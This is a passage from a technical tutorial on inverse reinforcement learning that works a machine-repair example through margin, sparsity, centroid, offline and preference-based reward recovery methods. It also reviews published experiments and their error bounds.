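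The values after the transplant stayed exactly at the prior, while those before it fell by an amount that varied with the patient's health. Erkin and colleagues called this surprising and suggested two explanations, which could both be true. Patients may value days with liver disease less than ordinary days, by an amount that depends on their MELD score. They may also prefer to be done with the decision.

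The units of the model may explain part of the result. Suppose that waiting 300 days would add 30 days to a patient's total expected life. Ignoring discounting, the program can cancel this gain by lowering the value of each waiting day by 0.1 days or by raising the value of an immediate transplant by 30 days. A program that looks for small changes, measured in days, will therefore tend to alter the waiting rewards, whatever the patient's real reasons were.

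Early transplants are common, so the question matters beyond one patient. Sandikci, Nemati Proon and colleagues (2008), in *Are Living-Donor Liver Transplants Timed to Maximize Life Expectancy?*, compared 387 patients with a model that maximised life expectancy, and found that about 85% had their transplant at a lower MELD score than the model advised. Other researchers have tried to explain the timing without changing the value of a day:

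- Batun, Schaefer and Roberts (2010), in *Optimal Liver Acceptance Policies for Risk-Sensitive Patients*, asked whether attitudes to risk could account for it. Of 468 patients, 61 behaved as if they were neutral towards risk, and risk aversion explained the decisions of another 157. The remaining 250 would have had to be risk-seeking.
- Kaufman and colleagues considered patients who are unsure how their disease will progress and guard against the worst plausible case. They proved that more uncertainty of this kind makes earlier transplants optimal. The cautious policies came closer to the real decisions for 26.7% of patients, but 53.5% had transplants even earlier than the most cautious policy advised.

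The inverse program of Erkin and colleagues could change only the rewards, so the rewards had to account for the whole discrepancy. The result estimates the patient's values if the rest of the model is right, but it is not evidence that quality of life explains the timing better than risk or uncertainty does.

### The largest margin

Without a prior, the analyst can follow Ng and Russell and choose the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. The version in slides from Brown University (2024) maximizes the sum of the observed action's advantages over every alternative in every state. These advantages are the Bellman slacks of the actions not taken. Doubling every reward doubles every slack, so the program has no finite optimum unless it also bounds the size of the rewards.

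For the machine, the sum of the two slacks is

1.2 r(Good,run) + 0.8 r(Worn,repair) − r(Good,repair) − r(Worn,run).

With all rewards between −1 and 1, the maximum sets the two observed actions to 1 and the other two to −1, so both slacks are 2. Under these rewards, the operator values repairs as much as production. The true slack for leaving a Worn machine alone is only 0.04, but maximizing the objective makes every choice as clear-cut as the bounds allow.

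The same bias appears when only the repair cost c is unknown. The slacks are 0.8 − 0.2c in Good and 0.4 − 0.6c in Worn, and both grow as c falls. The program therefore returns the lowest cost the analyst allows, which is zero if costs cannot be negative. A smallest-change program with a prior above 2/3 would return 2/3, the other end of the interval.

Another option is to maximise the gap in total reward between the demonstrator and one baseline policy. This is useful when the analyst knows what the demonstrator could have done and chose not to do. With "always run" as the baseline, the gap is

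[2 r(Good,run) + 3 r(Worn,repair) − 5 r(Worn,run)] / 15.

The reward for repairing a Good machine does not appear, because neither policy ever repairs one. With the same bounds as before, a solver could set this reward to 1, which would make repairing a Good machine forever as good as the observed policy. A large gap over one baseline therefore does not guarantee any gap over other policies.

Maximum margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced in 2006, compares the demonstrator with the best alternative policy and accounts for how similar the two are. It performs poorly if the demonstrator is suboptimal, according to slides from the University of Toronto, and records of real behaviour often contain mistakes.

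### Sparse rewards

An analyst may believe that only a few states or actions matter to the agent, as in a navigation problem where only reaching the goal earns a reward. For this case, the Brown slides add a penalty to the margin objective equal to a weight κ times the sum of the absolute values of the rewards. This penalty sets small contributions to exactly zero.

In the machine example, a reward stays non-zero only if its coefficient in the margin objective is larger than κ in absolute value. As κ rises, the rewards disappear in this order:

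- Below 0.8, all four rewards stay at 1 or −1.
- Between 0.8 and 1, the reward for repairing a Worn machine is zero.
- Between 1 and 1.2, only the reward for running a Good machine is left.
- Above 1.2, every reward is zero, and the degenerate answer is back.

In the third case, production is worth 1 and nothing else matters. This is a simple and plausible account of the operator, but it is wrong about the repair cost.

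A sparsity penalty can favour the wrong reward even when the true one is sparse. The machine's true rewards have two non-zero entries, 1 and −0.6. The shaped rewards from the last section, with free repairs and a positive reward for running a Worn machine, also have two, 0.85 and 0.3. Shaping leaves the slacks unchanged, so both sets of rewards have the same margins. But the penalty is 1.6κ for the true rewards and 1.15κ for the shaped ones, so the shaped rewards score higher on the objective. A sparsity penalty is therefore an assumption about how the agent's rewards are distributed over states and actions, and we cannot test it by observing behaviour in one environment.

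### The centre of the set

The margin objective pushes rewards to the edge of the allowed region. An analyst who wants to avoid extremes can average over the feasible set instead. Lazzati and Metelli's *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* is about choosing a policy for a new environment, and it compares three approaches:

- Best-case methods pick any feasible reward and use the policy that is optimal for it. This works only if the chosen reward happens to be close to the true one.
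- Worst-case methods choose the policy whose largest possible loss over the feasible set is smallest. They can be too cautious, and the optimisation is generally hard.
- Average-case methods minimise the expected loss under some weighting of the feasible rewards.

In the average-case problem, the policy with the smallest average loss is the one that is optimal for the average reward, which Lazzati and Metelli call the centroid. A policy's loss is its suboptimality gap, the best attainable total minus the policy's own total. The best attainable total is the same for every policy, and the policy's own total is linear in r, so minimizing the average loss means maximizing the policy's total under the average reward.

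The weighting is hard to choose because the feasible set is unbounded and the analyst has to cut it off somewhere. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the obvious choice, letting every reward range uniformly from −1 to 1, can favour some policies over others before anyone observes any behaviour. In the machine example, if the four rewards are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, run-then-repair is optimal with probability 0.287, compared with 0.25 under an even split among the four deterministic policies.

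To fix this, they bound the optimal values and the slacks instead of the rewards, and adjust the bound on the values so that every deterministic policy has the same volume of rewards. The centroid then follows from the explicit formula for feasible rewards, which combines the values v with the slacks z. The values are spread symmetrically around zero, so the terms in v average to zero. The slack is zero for each action the demonstrator takes. For every other action, it is uniform between zero and its bound, so it averages to half the bound. After a shift and a rescaling, the centroid gives 1 to every demonstrated action and 0 to every other action in the states the demonstrator visits. In unvisited states, their algorithm gives every action the same reward, 1 divided by the number of actions.

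This is quick to compute and does not require transition probabilities. In the original environment, it leads to a policy that is also optimal under the true reward, as long as the demonstrator was optimal. For the machine, it is the same as the largest-margin answer after a shift and a rescaling, and it also rewards repairs for their own sake.

An agent that plans with the centroid tries to repeat the demonstrated actions. Lazzati and Metelli show this in simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, where the expert moves right for a few steps and then stops. In the new environment, the arrow actions have the opposite effect, so "right" moves the agent left. The agent still tries to use the expert's actions in the states the expert visited. If the expert moved right to reach something, repeating the action would take the agent away from it.

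The machine example has a similar problem. Under the centroid, the operator repairs a Worn machine however quickly it wears out, because every demonstrated action earns 1. The real operator stops repairing when wear becomes likely enough. Averaging over c alone does not fix this. If c is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2/3, its average is 1/3, and an operator with that cost would also repair at any rate of wear.

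### Watching the agent under other conditions

Selection rules choose among rewards that fit the data equally well. New observations can rule out some of these rewards. The most useful observations come from an environment in which the remaining rewards predict different behaviour.

Suppose the observer knows every reward except c and has seen the operator repair Worn machines at q = 0.5, so that c is at most 2/3. The operator then moves to a machine that always wears out after one period of running (q = 1), and stops repairing. Under this policy, a Good machine earns 1 and then nothing, so v(Good) = 1 and v(Worn) = 0. Stopping is optimal only if repairing a Worn machine would not pay:

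−c + 0.5 × 1 ≤ 0, so c ≥ 0.5.

Together, the two observations put c between 0.5 and 0.667. This interval contains the true cost of 0.6 and excludes zero, the largest-margin answer.

More generally, repair is optimal when c ≤ 1/(1 + q), so each rate of wear q tests c against a different threshold. At q = 0.75 the operator also stops repairing, which raises the lower bound on c to 0.571. At q = 0.6 it repairs, which reduces the upper bound to 0.625. However, changing q can only test thresholds between 0.5 and 1. If the operator still repaired at q = 1, the observer would learn that c is at most 0.5 but could not narrow the range further by changing q.

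A different known discount factor works the same way. At q = 0.5, an operator with γ = 0.4 repairs only if c is at most 0.5. If that operator faces the same cost and doesn't repair, the observer again learns that c is at least 0.5.

These bounds assume that the rewards stay the same when the environment changes, but a machine that wears out faster might also produce less. If running the machine when Good earned only 0.8, the second observation would show only that c is at least 0.4.

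The choice of the new environment matters more when the observer knows none of the rewards. At q = 1, it is optimal to stop repairing under both the true rewards and the shaped rewards with free repairs, so an observation there cannot distinguish them. The operator would stop at any q above 0.667 under the true rewards but only above 0.833 under the shaped ones, so an observation at q = 0.75 can distinguish them.

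Observing an ordinary optimal agent cannot rule out the zero reward, no matter how many environments the analyst uses. Cao and colleagues cite work by Amin and Singh showing that well-chosen environments can identify a state-only reward up to scale and a constant shift. The analyst still has to set the scale by convention.

### Agents that randomise in a known way

If an agent receives an entropy bonus of known size, its choices reveal how much better one option is than another, as in the one-state example of the last section. For an MDP in which the bonus has weight η, Cao and colleagues prove that the policy determines the reward up to the choice of v:

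r(s,a) = η log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′).

This is the explicit formula again, with −η log π(a|s) in place of the slack, so only one value per state remains free. The zero reward is no longer always feasible. When every state has the same number of actions, it would make the agent choose uniformly among them, so it is feasible only if π is uniform.

Choosing v = 0 gives r(s,a) = η log π(a|s). Up to scale, this reward is also Lazzati and Metelli's centroid for such agents. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods effectively make this choice, which amounts to assuming the demonstrator is myopic. Every preference for a better future then appears in the reward as a preference for the action that leads there.

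A second environment can remove the remaining freedom. Let D be the difference v(Good) − v(Worn) at wear probability q. The operator's log-odds, multiplied by η, are

L_G = r(Good,run) − r(Good,repair) − γqD for running rather than repairing a Good machine

L_W = r(Worn,repair) − r(Worn,run) + γD for repairing rather than running a Worn one.

Now observe the same operator at another wear probability q̃, with log-odds L̃_G and L̃_W. Subtracting one environment's equations from the other's cancels the rewards and leaves two equations for D and its new value D̃. Their solution is

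D = [ (L_G − L̃_G) − q̃ (L̃_W − L_W) ] / [ γ (q̃ − q) ].

With D known, the formula for r gives all four rewards up to a common constant. Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general for two environments if the equations

w(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σₛ′ P̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′) for every s and a

hold only when w or w̃ is constant. The machine meets this condition if either q or γ changes.

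The result is fragile when the denominator q̃ − q is small. If q changes from 0.5 to 1, an error in the log-odds is multiplied by up to about 4 in D. If it changes only from 0.5 to 0.51, the factor is about 200. Cao and colleagues give the same warning in terms of singular values and stress that well-conditioned equations are often essential when the probabilities are estimated. The method also depends on η. If the analyst assumes an η twice the true value, all the recovered reward differences double.

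A finite horizon can sometimes replace the second environment. Cao and colleagues show that a single finite-horizon problem can identify the reward up to a constant if the reward is the same at every step, the terminal reward is known and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied outcomes. For the machine, two periods are enough. The last period has no future to consider, so the log-odds directly give the reward differences within each state. In the first period, the odds of running a Good machine also depend on how much worse it would be to have a Worn machine in the last period, which links the rewards of the two states. The observer needs many repetitions of the two-period problem to estimate these odds, whereas one long record can be enough in the infinite-horizon case.

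## Working from recorded behaviour

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the demonstrator's full policy and the transition probabilities. In practice, the observer often has only recorded trajectories: the states the demonstrator visited and the actions it took. Any estimate from these records contains errors, so the exact conditions for a feasible reward have to be replaced with approximate ones.

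### Estimating the occupancy measure

Suppose the file contains N independent trajectories of H steps each. Let N_t(s,a) be the number of trajectories in which the demonstrator is in state s and takes action a at step t. The natural estimate replaces each probability in the definition of the occupancy measure with the observed share:

d̂(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ N_t(s,a)/N, where t runs from 0 to H − 1.

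Four machines, each observed for three periods under the operator who runs a Good machine and repairs a Worn one, might give this record:

| Machine | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good, run | Good, run | Good, run |
| B | Good, run | Worn, repair | Good, run |
| C | Good, run | Good, run | Worn, repair |
| D | Good, run | Good, run | Good, run |

The estimate for (Good, run) is 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 × 3/4 + 0.25 × 3/4) = 0.781, and for (Worn, repair) it is 0.094. The true values are 0.8 and 0.2.

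The two estimates add up to 0.875, and the missing 0.125 is γ³. After a record of H steps, the remaining steps have total weight γ^H. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, omitting those steps can change the demonstrator's total reward by up to γ^H. Getting this error below 0.01 requires a record of seven steps when γ = 0.5 and 459 when γ = 0.99. Rescaling the estimates to sum to 1 does not remove the error, because a short record gives too much weight to the early periods, when the machine is more often Good. Even with unlimited three-period trajectories, the rescaled estimates would be 0.821 and 0.179.

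The formula also assumes that the starting state of every trajectory is drawn from μ. If an analyst cuts one long log into pieces, each piece starts in whatever state the process had reached, and d̂ estimates the occupancy measure for that mixture of starting states instead of μ.

Sampling error shrinks as the number of trajectories, N, grows. Each entry of d̂ is an average of N numbers between 0 and 1, so its standard error is at most 0.5/√N, or 0.05 for 100 trajectories. An error of that size is tolerable for a common state-action pair but can exceed the true entry for a rare one. A pair that occurs in one trajectory in 200 has a 61% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100.

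The demonstrator usually spends little time in states missing from the record. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) bounds the expected share at each step by 4S/(9N) for S states and N trajectories, which is 4.4% for 10 states and 100 trajectories. But the feasible reward set is sensitive to which state-action pairs have zero mass. If the demonstrator avoids an action, the action's reward can be arbitrarily low, whereas if the demonstrator uses it even occasionally, its Bellman slack must be exactly zero. When an action is missing from the record, we can't tell whether the demonstrator avoids it or has not needed it yet.

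### Why the estimate breaks the flow constraints

In the four-machine record, the mass leaving Worn is 0.094. The discounted mass arriving should be 0.25 × 0.781 = 0.195, so the estimate violates the flow constraint for Worn. The gap is partly due to chance, since machines wore out after only two of the first seven runs instead of about half. Truncation also contributes, because a machine that wears out in the third period becomes Worn only after the record ends.

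Treating such an estimate as exact leads to false conclusions. After rescaling, the Worn share is 0.107, but an operator who always runs Good machines cannot keep that share below 0.2. To match 0.107, an observer would have to conclude that the operator sometimes repairs Good machines, which never happens in the record. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) proves that a learning algorithm can make the same mistake. In its example, the expert reaches each of two states in half of N trajectories on average, but the actual counts vary by about √N. A learner trained to match the observed frequencies may depart from the expert's policy to do so, and the probability of this doesn't shrink as N grows.

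Estimating the transition probabilities from the same file removes part of the problem, because the demonstrator's estimates then nearly balance. Every recorded arrival in a state is also a recorded departure from it, except at the two ends of a trajectory. But the errors do not cancel for other policies, which use the same transitions in different proportions. Since feasibility depends on comparing the demonstrator with other policies, the program must allow some violation of the flow constraints.

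### The offline program

Learning is "offline" if the observer has a fixed dataset and cannot collect more data. Because the observer has no control over which states and actions the dataset covers, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) redefine the feasible reward set for this setting in *Offline Inverse RL*. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present the linear-programming version in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*. Their estimated reward set is a polyhedron, so an analyst can add further linear constraints and optimise over it. They mention a concurrent method by Zhao, Wang and Bai that penalises the rewards of rarely visited state-action pairs, which makes the estimated set non-convex.

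Their first step is to rescale the occupancy program. The usual estimate of P(s′|s,a) divides by the number of times the pair occurs, so for a pair seen twice it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. To avoid this division, let d_E be the demonstrator's occupancy measure and, for each pair the demonstrator uses, define

w(s,a) = d(s,a)/d_E(s,a) and u(s,a) = d_E(s,a) r(s,a).

The total reward becomes Σ u(s,a) w(s,a), and the flow constraints become

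Σₐ d_E(s,a) w(s,a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ d_E(s′,a′,s) w(s′,a′),

where d_E(s′,a′,s) is the discounted share of steps on which the demonstrator takes a′ in s′ and lands in s. Apart from the starting distribution, every coefficient is now a simple average over trajectories. The demonstrator's own solution is w = 1 for every pair it uses.

The second step replaces the equalities with a limit ε_x on the sum of their absolute violations. In the dual, this adds a cost of ε_x times the largest absolute state value. The third step allows a duality gap of ε_g, because the estimates contain errors and the demonstrator may be slightly suboptimal. The estimated set then consists of all u and v that satisfy

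(1 − γ) Σₛ μ(s) v(s) + ε_x maxₛ |v(s)| − Σ u(s,a) ≤ ε_g

d̂(s,a) v(s) − γ Σₛ′ d̂(s,a,s′) v(s′) ≥ u(s,a)

−d̂(s,a) ≤ u(s,a) ≤ d̂(s,a).

The last line keeps rewards between −1 and 1. To recover the rewards, the analyst divides u(s,a) by d̂(s,a) and sets the reward of every unseen state-action pair to zero.

Suppose the machine's operator forgets one repair in twenty, and the observer knows the operator's exact occupancy measure and every reward except the repair cost c. With a gap allowance of ε_g = 0, the only feasible cost is 2/3, as for any operator who mixes the two actions. With ε_g = 0.001, c can be anywhere from 0.503 to 0.672, which includes the true value of 0.6. With ε_g = 0.005, the lower end falls to −0.15, and the observer can no longer tell whether repairs cost anything.

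An allowance also needs a fixed reward scale, because dividing every reward by 100 divides the demonstrator's suboptimality gap by 100. If all the rewards are unknown, any reward function will therefore pass the test for a positive ε_g once it is scaled down enough. The selection step separates good candidates from bad ones. Kim and colleagues maximise the gap over a baseline policy in this step, which favours large rewards, and a reward can be large only if it fits the demonstrator well.

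### What the error bound covers

Kim and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, every reward in the estimated set makes the demonstrator optimal to within

ε = ε_g + (1 + B) γ^H + (1 − γ^H) √(2 log(1/δ)/N) + B (1 − γ^H) √(2SA log(2/δ)/N),

where A is the number of actions. For long trajectories and a small ε_g, the error is of order √(SA/N), so halving it takes four times as many trajectories. The parameter B limits the policies in the comparison to those that use each pair at most B times as often as the demonstrator does.

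If the demonstrator is deterministic, this restriction excludes every policy that acts differently in a state the demonstrator visits. Such a policy uses a state-action pair with d_E = 0, and no value of B is large enough to cover it. The formal definition sets w to zero for these pairs, but this does not extend the guarantee to such policies, as the machine example shows. Suppose the reward is −1 for both actions that run-then-repair takes and zero for the two it never takes. With perfect data, state values of −2 satisfy every constraint with no duality gap, so the program accepts this reward. Yet the operator earns −1 in total and could earn 0 by repairing a Good machine forever. The error arises because the program has no Bellman inequality for an unseen pair. An analyst who knows the transitions for these pairs should add the missing inequalities.

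The bound is also very loose. With 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.95, B = 100 and δ = 0.1, reducing the truncation term to 0.1 requires trajectories of 135 steps, and reducing the last term to 0.1 requires about 120 million such trajectories.

### Adding pairwise comparisons

People can often say which of two trajectories they prefer even when they cannot demonstrate good behaviour themselves. If ψ(s,a) is the discounted number of times a pair occurs in a trajectory, the trajectory's reward is Σ ψ(s,a) r(s,a), which is linear in r. A preference for trajectory 1 over trajectory 2 therefore adds one linear constraint:

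Σ r(s,a) [ψ₁(s,a) − ψ₂(s,a)] ≥ −ε_r.

A positive ε_r tolerates conflicting answers, and a negative one requires the preferred trajectory to win by a margin.

Comparisons between records can give a bound on c that behaviour alone cannot. Suppose a manager judges three-period records by their discounted profit. In one record, the operator runs a Good machine, repairs it when it wears out and runs it again, for a profit of 1.25 − 0.5c. In the other, he runs a Good machine and leaves it Worn, for a profit of 1. If the manager prefers the second record, c is at least 0.5, and the operator's behaviour already showed that c is at most 2/3. The inference would fail if the manager also considered the machine's condition after the third period.

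The usual alternative is to assume a probabilistic model of the evaluator and find the rewards that make the answers most likely. In the common Bradley–Terry–Luce model, evaluators make more mistakes when two options are closer in reward. Kim and colleagues give an example in which this method fails, with three options and an evaluator who always prefers the third to the second and the second to the first. If the evaluator compares the first two more than about 40 times as often as the last two, and never compares the first with the third, the likelihood method ranks the second option highest. The many consistent answers about the first pair push the second option's reward up, and the limit on the size of the rewards keeps the third option's reward below it. The linear constraints give the correct ranking because they do not depend on how often an answer occurs.

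Ignoring frequency is a disadvantage when evaluators make mistakes, because one wrong answer constrains the reward as much as a hundred correct ones. According to Kim and colleagues, a reward that fits N_q comparisons will, with probability 1 − δ, fail on a new one at most √(log(1/δ)/(2N_q)) of the time, or about 4% for 1,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05. But their proof treats the reward as if the analyst had fixed it before seeing the comparisons. A reward chosen because it fits them can do worse, especially if there are more unknown rewards than comparisons, so holding some comparisons back for testing is safer.

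### The 2024 experiment

Kim and colleagues tested the program on random MDPs with 10 states, 2 actions and γ = 0.95. The first action always earned 1.0 and the second 0.9. The demonstrator took the better action with probability 0.52, and each trajectory had 20 steps. They ran 200 experiments for each sample size and measured the distance between the best occupancy measure under the true reward and the best one under the estimated reward.

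The linear programs generally had smaller errors than a maximum-likelihood method. A gap allowance of 0.001/√N worked better than one of 0.01/√N. Adding comparisons reduced the error further, and comparisons that gave the strength of the preference helped more than those that gave only the choice.

These results support the method but not its error bound. With these settings γ^H is 0.36, so the truncation term alone is about 36, while the total rewards of any two policies can differ by at most 2. The demonstrator also used both actions almost equally often, which avoids the problem of unseen state-action pairs. One third of the linear program's trajectories came from a policy that chose at random, and the selection step treated that policy as worse than the demonstrator. That ranking is valuable information when the demonstrator picks the better action only 52% of the time.

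### Several imperfect demonstrators

Records often come from several people of differing skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding demonstrators who are known to be slightly suboptimal can shrink the feasible set substantially. If a demonstrator loses at most a known amount, the actions that only this demonstrator takes can't be very bad, which limits the Bellman slack of those actions. The method still needs one optimal demonstrator, and another who behaves exactly the same way adds nothing.

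In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim and colleagues drop that requirement. The analyst declares a level ε_k for each demonstrator k, which is an upper bound on its suboptimality gap under the true reward. A reward r is feasible if some v satisfies the Bellman inequalities and

(1 − γ) Σₛ μ(s) v(s) − Σ d_k(s,a) r(s,a) ≤ ε_k for every k.

All the demonstrators can share one v because the best attainable total does not depend on who is acting. Each additional demonstrator adds one row to the program. As in the single-demonstrator version, the rewards sum to 1, which also fixes the scale of the declared levels.

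Suppose the observer of the machine knows every reward except c and has records of two imperfect operators. The first never repairs anything and loses at most 0.02 in total reward. The second repairs every Worn machine but also repairs a Good one in 10% of periods, and loses at most 0.06. The first record implies that c is at least 0.567, since at a lower cost never repairing would lose more than 0.02. The second implies that c is between 0.325 and 0.697. Together, the two records put c between 0.567 and 0.697, although neither operator is optimal.

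The answer depends heavily on the declared levels. The first operator's true gap is 0.013. Declaring 0.005 raises the lower bound on c to 0.642, which excludes the true cost, while declaring 0.15 pushes the lower bound below zero. When the levels are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them gradually while checking the reward's performance on separate data. They acknowledge that a more principled method is needed.

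A new demonstrator can never enlarge the set. It shrinks the set exactly when its declared level is smaller than its largest suboptimality gap under any reward still in the set. Checking this is difficult because it requires maximising a convex function, so the paper also gives a simpler sufficient condition. Let n be the number of pairs that earlier demonstrators used, and let m be the share of time that the new one spends on other pairs. The set shrinks if the new level is below m/n. This is because the set contains the reward that assigns 1/n to every pair already seen and zero to the rest. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, but the new one falls short of the optimum by m/n, so a level below m/n excludes it. With 100 pairs already seen and m = 0.3, the new level must be below 0.003. The threshold is low partly because the rewards sum to 1, which makes the average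 reward small.

Two further theorems bound how suboptimal the truly optimal policy can be under the remaining rewards. The first bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to the optimal occupancy measure and has low declared levels. The second can be small even if every demonstrator is poor, as long as each badly wrong reward conflicts with at least one demonstrator. That demonstrator's declared level must also be close to its actual gap under some reward that makes the optimal policy optimal, because levels that are safe but much too high will not rule out wrong rewards.

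### Tests with simulated demonstrators

Kim and colleagues compared their method with maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that demonstrators choose better actions with higher probability and finds the reward that makes the recorded choices most likely. The test was a 20 × 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that move the agent elsewhere. In one case, each new demonstrator knew how to use one more portal than the last, and the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew only one portal, so their knowledge was complementary. Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps. The table gives the mean suboptimality gap of the truly optimal policy under the recovered reward, over 20 random maps:

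| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Complementary | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

The difference is clearest in the complementary case, where 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignore any given portal. Maximum-entropy IRL pools all the records. The feasible-set method treats each record as a separate constraint, so those 19 records cannot override the record of the one demonstrator who knows the portal.

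However, a constant reward would get a perfect score of zero on this measure because it makes every policy optimal. The selection step makes a constant reward unlikely, but a better test would train an agent on the recovered reward and evaluate it under the true one.

The second test used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic questions that require one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The trained model then scored the correct answer and an answer with one wrong tool name. The correct answer scored higher 70.2% of the time with the feasible-set method, averaged over one to five demonstrators, and 32.3% of the time with maximum-entropy IRL. The feasible-set method's rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five.

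These simulated demonstrators make much tidier errors than people do. They never confuse two real tools, and the placeholder marks every gap in their knowledge. Human demonstrators may share the same misconception, in which case no record in the file would conflict with the wrong reward. The feasible-set method was also given a baseline answer made up entirely of placeholders, which may account for part of its advantage. In both tests, the declared level was 0.1 for every demonstrator. The method evidently worked with this one rough setting, but the tests do not show how quickly its results worsen when the levels are wrong, which is the main risk in practice. The language-model test compared scores for given answers but did not train a model to produce better ones.

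### When only a policy is wanted

Sometimes the observer doesn't need to know what the demonstrator values and only wants a policy that performs at least as well. This is apprenticeship learning, which Abbeel and Ng introduced in 2004. The true reward is an unknown weighted average of k known basis rewards R₁, …, R_k. For a car, these might measure speed, collisions and staying on the road. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, find the policy with one linear program:

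maximise b

subject to Σ Rᵢ(s,a) d(s,a) − Vᵢ ≥ b for i = 1, …, k, the flow constraints and d(s,a) ≥ 0,

where Vᵢ is the demonstrator's estimated total for the basis reward Rᵢ. The program maximises the smallest improvement over the demonstrator on any basis reward. Since the true reward is an average of the basis rewards, the apprentice's total exceeds the demonstrator's by at least b, whatever the weights are, apart from errors in estimating the Vᵢ. The optimal b is never negative if the estimates are exact, because the apprentice can always copy the demonstrator.

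In the machine example, one basis reward is 1 for running a Good machine and the other is −1 for repairing a Worn one. The demonstrator is the operator who repairs every Worn machine and 10% of Good ones. The program returns a policy that always runs a Good machine and repairs a Worn one with probability 0.65. This policy improves on the demonstrator by 0.033 on both basis rewards. At the true repair cost of 0.6, it earns 0.677, compared with 0.624 for the demonstrator and 0.68 for the best policy, although the true cost was not an input to the program.

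This improvement depends on knowing which direction is better for each basis reward. For an analyst who does not know, Syed and colleagues suggest also including the negative of each basis reward. The apprentice then has to match the demonstrator's total on every basis reward, because any gain on one is a loss on its negative.

The earlier algorithm of Syed and Schapire reached the same worst-case guarantee by solving a long series of MDPs. After each solution it increased the weight of the basis rewards on which the current policy did badly. Syed and colleagues compared the running times on grid worlds in which each basis reward marks one region:

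| Grid | Basis rewards | Series of MDPs, with policy iteration | One linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 5.8 s | 1.5 s |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,470 s | 589 s |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 1,402 s | 11 s |

Linear programming is usually slower than policy iteration on a single MDP, but here solving one linear program replaces solving many MDPs. The speed advantage was greatest when there were many basis rewards.

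The linear program did worse than the older algorithm when the demonstrator was far from optimal. In a driving simulator, one demonstrator always drove at top speed but hit other cars and left the road. Averaged over 10,000 random sets of weights, this demonstrator scored 8.25, the linear program 8.84 and the older algorithm 9.83. The ranking was the same for two other flawed demonstrators. The demonstrator already had the highest possible score for speed, so the smallest improvement could not exceed zero. Any policy that kept the speed and did no worse on the other two measures was therefore optimal for the program, including policies that hardly improved the driving. A second linear program could break these ties by keeping b at its optimum and maximising the average improvement.

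Choosing good basis rewards can be difficult. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, replace them with a prior estimate r̂ of the whole reward function. They minimise

α Σ [r(s,a) − r̂(s,a)]² + Σ d_E(s,a) z(s,a)

over rewards and values for which every Bellman slack z(s,a) is non-negative. The second term is the demonstrator's suboptimality gap when v is optimal, so α sets the importance of the prior relative to the demonstration. The apprentice then follows a policy that is optimal for the resulting reward.

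In the earlier example of the operator who never repairs, with only c unknown and a prior of 0.5, the program returns c = 2/3 if α is 0.6 or less. This is the smallest cost at which never repairing is optimal. At α = 5 it returns 0.52, close to the prior. It returns the true cost of 0.6 at α = 1, but the analyst could not identify that value of α from the data. Junca and Leiva leave the choice of α as an open problem.

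The test problem was a shop that can hold up to 15 units of stock. The true costs were 3 per unit ordered and 0.5 per unit held, and the selling price was 15. The demonstrator behaved as if ordering cost 5 and holding cost 8, and so kept too little stock. The prior was 4 for ordering, 2 for holding and 14 for the price. With α = 0.1, the method recovered 3.4, 2.3 and 14.1. The apprentice's policy matched the optimal one except at the five highest stock levels, where it ordered one or two units. The estimates of the ordering cost and price were better than the prior, but the holding cost moved further from the true value, towards the demonstrator's. This result could be good enough for an analyst who wanted only an ordering policy, but not for one who wanted to know the holding cost, because the estimate was more than four times the true value.

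## Recovering discount factors, constraints and beliefs

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the demonstrator's discount factor, its constraints and its beliefs about what its actions lead to. A mistake about any of these distorts the recovered rewards, as may have happened with the transplant patient. The observer can instead treat all three as unknowns, along with the rewards.

This changes the mathematics. The optimality conditions are

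v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every s and a,

with equality for the actions the policy takes. They are linear when only r and v are unknown. An unknown γ or P multiplies the unknown values, which makes the conditions bilinear: they are linear in either group of unknowns if we fix the other group, but not in both together.

### An unknown discount factor

Suppose the operator runs a Good machine and repairs a Worn one, and the observer knows everything except the repair cost c and the discount factor γ. The policy's values satisfy

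v(Good) = 1 + 0.5γ v(Good) + 0.5γ v(Worn)

v(Worn) = −c + γ v(Good).

Leaving a Worn machine alone must not pay, so v(Worn) ≥ γ v(Worn), which requires v(Worn) ≥ 0. At the highest cost that the operator would accept, v(Worn) is exactly zero. The first equation then gives v(Good) = 2/(2 − γ), and the second gives c = γ v(Good). Repair is therefore optimal when

c ≤ 2γ/(2 − γ).

| Discount factor γ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
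|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest repair cost c | 0.105 | 0.353 | 0.667 | 1.077 | 1.636 | 1.960 |

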